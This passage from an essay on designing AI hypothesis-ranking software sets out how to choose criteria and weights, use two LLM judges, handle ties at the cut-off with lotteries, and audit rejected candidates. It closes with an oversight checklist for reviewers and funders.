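If tests like these show that the ranking stage determines most of what a laboratory investigates, the software's builder can change how candidates reach the scientist. The design decisions below follow the order in which the software runs: criteria, judges, cut-off, and what happens to rejected candidates. Each change gives the scientist some control but requires computing or her time.

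### Criteria

Before a run starts, the software can list every criterion it will use to rank and filter hypotheses, mark the defaults, and ask the scientist to accept, edit or delete each one and weight those she keeps. If a decision belongs to the person whose reasons determined it, more of the later exclusions are then hers.

The weights mean little to her until she can see how they change the ranking. Suppose the protein idea scores 3 out of 10 for novelty and 8 for both plausibility and ease of testing, while the leaky membrane idea scores 8 for novelty and 5 for the other two. If novelty has weight w and the other two criteria share the rest, the protein idea totals 8 − 5w and the membrane idea totals 5 + 3w. The protein idea leads 7.0 to 5.6 when novelty has 20 percent of the weight, but trails 5.5 to 6.5 when it has 50 percent. The two ideas tie at 37.5 percent.

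Software can repeat this for all sixty candidates and mark which ones stay in the top ten under every weighting the biologist finds reasonable. If nine of the ten stay, she can stop worrying about weights. If only three do, setting the weights is a large part of the research decision, and she should know that before she starts reading.

Ranking candidates separately on each criterion mostly takes more computing. LLM judges agree with scientists more when they compare candidates than when they score them, so each criterion needs its own set of comparisons. If each candidate appears in twenty comparisons, sixty candidates need 600 comparisons for one criterion and 1,800 for three.

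Weights can also cause problems. A strict requirement, such as an instrument the laboratory must own, should stay a yes-or-no rule, because in a weighted sum a high novelty score could offset the lack of that instrument. A scientist might also adjust the weights until her favourite hypothesis ranks first. The choice would still be hers, but the ranking would no longer be a check on it. DeBardeleben recommends that every ranking rule have an owner in the institution and a record of changes, which would at least make such adjustments visible.

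Some criteria do harm only when applied repeatedly. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare two imagined projects on AI-driven news systems. One concerns a language with few speakers, no established dataset and no agreed measure of success, and the other concerns English, with data and preliminary results in hand. A panel could reasonably call the English project more feasible each time, but if it always does, the other language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. A hypothesis-ranking system that rewards ease of testing could keep a neglected organism poorly studied in the same way. One remedy is to list separately the hypotheses whose only weakness is missing groundwork, so that a scientist can decide whether to do it.

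### Judges

With one LLM judge, the biologist cannot tell a weak candidate from one that the model scores too low. A second judge built on a different model gives her another ranking to compare. If the two judges' scores correlate at 0.6 and follow bell curves, their top tens from a pool of sixty will share only four or five candidates. If the shortlist includes every candidate in either top ten, she will have about fifteen to read instead of ten. Both ranks appear beside each candidate, or stay hidden until she has read it if she wants to avoid deferring to them.

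Research on grant applications supports using a model as an additional opinion. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, had six open models score 2,267 applications to two UK research councils. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an average correlation of 0.19 with individual reviewers, who correlated at 0.24 with each other. The gap was much wider for funding panel members, who correlated at 0.14 with the model and 0.38 with each other. Yusuf considers these correlations too weak for models to replace experts at the final stage, but suggests that a model could stand in for one reviewer or help check for bias. Gemma 3 27B is small by late-2026 standards, so stronger models may do better.

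One study of peer review gives little support for automatically promoting a candidate that one judge loves and the other dislikes. Some funders use a similar rule, called a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) tested the idea on 10,625 papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected, using later citations as the outcome. With extra places equal to 10 percent of the year's acceptances, papers chosen for one reviewer's unusually strong support did about as well as papers drawn by lot. Papers with the next-highest average scores from the panel placed 7.75 percentile points higher than those with one strong supporter.

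Citations are a crude measure of worth, and the reviewers were human, but the result suggests that disagreement between judges is a reason for the scientist to look at a candidate, not for the software to promote it. Two judges can also agree because they learned the same mistake. To make them more independent, a builder could give the second judge different instructions or replace it with a method that isn't an LLM.

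### Cut-off

Robin's fifth and sixth drugs may have been nearly indistinguishable to its judge, but the list still ranked one above the other. A more accurate list would give each candidate a range of ranks. The software can calculate this range by repeatedly resampling the comparisons, recomputing the ranking and recording how much each candidate's rank changes. Candidates whose ranges cross the cut-off are effectively tied.

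The tied group can be large. In the earlier example of thirty drugs, the gap between two win rates near the cut-off had a standard error of about 15 points. About eleven drugs have win rates within that distance of the boundary between fifth and sixth place, and seven of those are below it. Showing the tie would therefore give the scientists about seven more reports to read, and would let them make a decision that would otherwise be left to chance.

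Research funders face the same problem, and several now settle it by lottery. Reviewers usually sort proposals into three groups. The best are funded, the worst are rejected, and the funder draws lots among the rest. CoARA, a coalition for reforming research assessment, argues in *Assessment lotteries* (2026) that this frees reviewers to make the distinctions they are good at. Funders vary in how much they leave to chance. Since 2022, the British Academy has drawn lots among all applications for its small research grants that meet a quality threshold. The Research on Research Institute's *Funding high-risk research* describes a programme that the Austrian Science Fund has run since 2019, in which the board screens proposals for plausibility, an international jury identifies the fundable ones, and a partial lottery decides among them.

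Sorting candidates into three groups still requires two cut-offs. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found that under existing designs, changing one review by one point could shift a proposal's chance of selection by more than 0.3. They propose a lottery in which the chance rises steadily with the score, so that a small change in score causes only a small change in the chance. Each candidate's chance is w × score + b, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The slope w determines how much small differences in score matter, and b makes the chances add up to the number of places. In their example, four candidates compete for two places with w = 2 and b = −0.6. A score of 0.4 gives a chance of 0.2 and a score of 0.7 gives 0.8, while the other two candidates have chances of 0 and 1.

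Bram Nauta, an electronics researcher, objects that science will suffer if funders discourage expert judgement (Nauta (2026), in *Lottery proposals*). This objection is stronger for a laboratory than for a large funding agency. A funder draws lots after its experts have failed to separate the proposals, whereas in Robin's case only an LLM judge has failed to separate the drugs. The scientist should therefore have the first chance to break ties at the cut-off. If she can't separate the candidates either, drawing lots at least makes it clear that the choice is arbitrary.

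Filling the whole list by rank also works poorly, because seven of the yeast biologist's top ten might be variants of the protein idea. The software could instead allow at most two candidates from each cluster of similar ideas and fill the remaining places with the best candidates from other clusters. She could then choose between mechanisms as well as between versions of one mechanism. However, a weaker candidate may replace a third protein idea, which is a loss if the protein explanation is right.

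Clusters can mislead because software that groups candidates by wording may put one mechanism in several clusters, and because ideas in different clusters may share a mistaken assumption. DeBardeleben suggests that research facilities reserve some capacity for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of their programme. On a shortlist of ten, one place could go to a candidate that contradicts an assumption shared by the other nine. The builder would probably have to request such a candidate explicitly, since language models rarely generate null hypotheses.

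### Rejects

In 2026, a research-funding network called CRANE used AI to reject half of the applications to its cybersecurity research call before any person had seen them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Ten days later, Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported that, after a backlash from academics, CRANE had promised to look again at every application. It could promise this only because the applications still existed. Scientists can likewise reassess rejected hypotheses only if the system hasn't deleted or overwritten them.

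Rejecting half is also a severe cut for a weak judge. Nobody has published how well CRANE's tool agreed with experts, but the risk can be estimated from Yusuf's best model, whose scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a judge like that would reject about a third of the reviewers' favourite 10 percent if it discarded its bottom half, and about 4 percent of them if it discarded only its bottom tenth. A weak judge can therefore discard the candidates it scores lowest fairly safely, but it should not make deep cuts.

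For every rejected hypothesis, the system should keep the full text, the step that dropped it, the criterion it failed, the judge's reason and the sources the judge could search. Storage costs almost nothing, and the record becomes more useful as results come in. Zitnik envisions AI that continuously reviews hypotheses against new experimental results, while scientists choose the experiments. If the protein hypothesis fails in the laboratory, such a system could bring back the leaky-membrane hypothesis, as long as it had kept the record.

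Busy people won't search a searchable archive. The judge's reasons may also persuade a scientist who does search it to accept a rejection, since people who saw an AI's reasons relied on its advice more. The interface could show her the candidate first and the reason for rejection only after she has formed a view.

A more dependable method is to show the scientist some of the hypotheses the software rejected. The software picks a few at random and mixes them into the shortlist, unlabelled and in the same format as the rest. After she reviews the list, the laboratory counts how many of the rejected hypotheses she would have wanted to test.

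The number of rejects she needs to read depends on how common good ones are. If a share p of the rejects are good, the chance of drawing none in n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one, (1 − p)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). At p = 0.1, this is 28.4, so she needs to read 29. The table also covers a scientist who recognises a good reject only 70 percent of the time, which replaces p with 0.7p. The last column assumes half an hour of reading per candidate.

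| Share of rejects that are good | Draws needed | Draws needed if she recognises 70% of good ones | Reading time for the first figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 42 | 14.5 hours |
| 5% | 59 | 85 | 29.5 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 427 | 149.5 hours |

The formula assumes a large pool. If the yeast biologist has only fifty rejects and five are good, 22 draws are enough, because each draw noticeably shrinks the pool.

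She can spread the reading out by checking five random rejects with each of six shortlists, for thirty in total. If she wants to test none of them, she can be 95 percent confident that she would want to test fewer than about one in ten of all the rejects, assuming that the six runs are similar. An audit this size can reveal that a ranking discards many good ideas, but it would probably miss a few excellent ones. If only 1 percent of the rejects are good, there is a 26 percent chance that the thirty she reads include at least one of them.

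Random slots add candidates to the shortlist without committing the laboratory to testing them. Five extra candidates take the biologist two and a half hours to read. The laboratory can run only two tests every two months, but a candidate the judge ranked fifty-third gets one only if she prefers it to the higher-ranked candidates. In that case, the judge's ranking alone would have kept a candidate she wanted off the shortlist. Random slots are harder to justify where reading is slow, as with a forty-page proposal that takes a specialist a day to check. Short summaries would help there, though they might leave out the detail that makes a reject interesting.

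Wang's results support a narrower form of the objection. Continuing down the ranking found better-cited papers than a lottery did, so a laboratory that only wants a few more good candidates should take the eleventh, twelfth and thirteenth. A random draw is meant to reveal good candidates that the ranking placed much lower, which those three cannot do. It is better to treat random slots as part of checking the system and to allocate them separately.

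Funding lotteries generally draw from proposals that have already passed a quality threshold, so they are a better precedent for drawing lots between tied candidates than for reading rejected ones. They also show that random selection can produce evidence. In 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand began awarding some funding at random among shortlisted applicants. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues used this in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* to compare 88 funded and unfunded researchers as if in a clinical trial. A laboratory that draws lots between tied candidates and later tests those not chosen could learn whether its cut-off was meaningful.

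### A selection with growing human weight

In *HybridQuestion*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave people more influence as the list got shorter. They wanted to identify the top scientific questions for 2026 in five fields. In each field, six language models proposed 100 questions each, then voted to cut the 600 to 100. Next, 30 graduate students and 70 AI voters, with equal votes, cut the 100 to 30. Finally, 10 professors and 30 AI voters each cast 10 votes on the remaining 30, and a professor's vote counted seven times as much as an AI vote. In each field, the top 10 became finalists and the top two made the published list.

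Professors therefore controlled 700 of the 1,000 points in the last round, and any five of them could outvote all thirty AI voters on a question. This mattered in the field of artificial intelligence, where one candidate question was how to build evaluation standards that capture real-world reliability. Seven professors and no AI voters chose it, giving it 49 points, more than AI votes alone could have given any question.

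The earlier rounds protected people's preferences less. In the second, AI voters outnumbered students 70 to 30, so a question that every student approved and every AI voter ignored would have received 30 votes out of 100. The leading question in artificial intelligence received 81. In the first round, people had no votes, and nobody knows how many of the 500 discarded questions the professors would have liked. Narrowing 600 questions to two amounts to 8.2 bits. The models alone accounted for 2.6 of those bits, the mixed panel with an AI majority for 1.7, and the round that professors dominated for 3.9.

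GPT-5 also simulated all 100 AI voters, each with a different invented background. Their votes are probably closer to one opinion repeated than to 100 independent opinions, so weighting by headcount gave GPT-5 a lot of influence in the second round.

Zhao and colleagues ran the same procedure for the top breakthroughs of 2025. In artificial intelligence, the distance between the human and AI votes (0 means identical) fell from 0.394 to 0.209 between the last two rounds for breakthroughs, but only from 0.370 to 0.352 for future questions. The voters and the voting rules both changed between rounds, so the cause of the fall is unclear. The larger final distance for questions fits the idea that people and models agree more about what has already succeeded than about what to try next, and a research shortlist is about the latter. Anyone copying this design could improve it with little extra work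 by adding a random sample of the 500 discarded questions to the students' ballot.

### When to leave the choice to the ranking stage

Some choices are not worth a scientist's time. If a computer can check candidates quickly and exactly, a bad ranking only delays the good ones, and anyone can measure the ranking's errors by checking the rejects. The 299 draws that would take a biologist nearly four working weeks to read might take a computer a few minutes.

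DeBardeleben cites the degree–diameter problem, which asks how large a network can be if each point has a limited number of links and any two points are within a certain number of steps of each other. A public table tracks the best known answers for 126 versions of the problem. From the start of 2026 to 7 October, it logged 192 new records across 80 of those versions. A computer can confirm each record by counting links and steps, so a mathematician gains little by choosing which candidate networks to check.

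An exact check can confirm a proof, but it can't show that the theorem was worth proving. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and released 722 manuscripts in October 2026. The scarce resource then became the attention of mathematicians who could review and absorb the results, so someone still has to choose what they read first.

Simulations are a harder case because they are easy to run but inexact. DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that can survive extreme conditions. Simulations cut 10,000 compositions to forty, a research programme chooses six of those to make, and the instrument schedule has room for two. The simulations account for 8 of the 12.3 bits of narrowing. Relying on them this much is reasonable if the laboratory has compared their predictions with measurements, including measurements of materials they rejected. Without that comparison, the simulations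 are another filter of unknown quality.

A ranking stage can also be tested on past decisions before it is used for new ones. UKRI, Britain's main public research funder, announced in September 2026 that it would compare AI's conclusions about past applications with its panels' decisions. This is a safe place to start because no applicant loses anything. However, the comparison can show only whether the AI agrees with the panels, not whether either was right.

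### A checklist for reviewers and funders

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can give people responsibility for an outcome without the power to change it. To intervene, they argue, a person needs enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to do something about it. A reviewer or funder who wants to know whether a scientist had both can ask:

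- Who set each criterion and weight, and which shortlisted candidates would drop out under other weights the scientist would accept?
- Did a second, different judge rank the candidates, and could the scientist see where the two disagreed?
- Which candidates were tied at the cut-off, and who or what broke the tie?
- How many distinct mechanisms did the shortlist contain, and did any candidate challenge an assumption the others shared?
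- Can the scientist open any rejected candidate, see why the system dropped it and put it back?
- How many random rejects did she read without knowing what they were, and how many did she want to test?
- Do the authors report how many candidates entered and left each stage?
- Has anyone tested whether a different scientist, given the same candidates, would have chosen differently?
- If nobody read the rejects, what cheap and exact check took the place of reading them?
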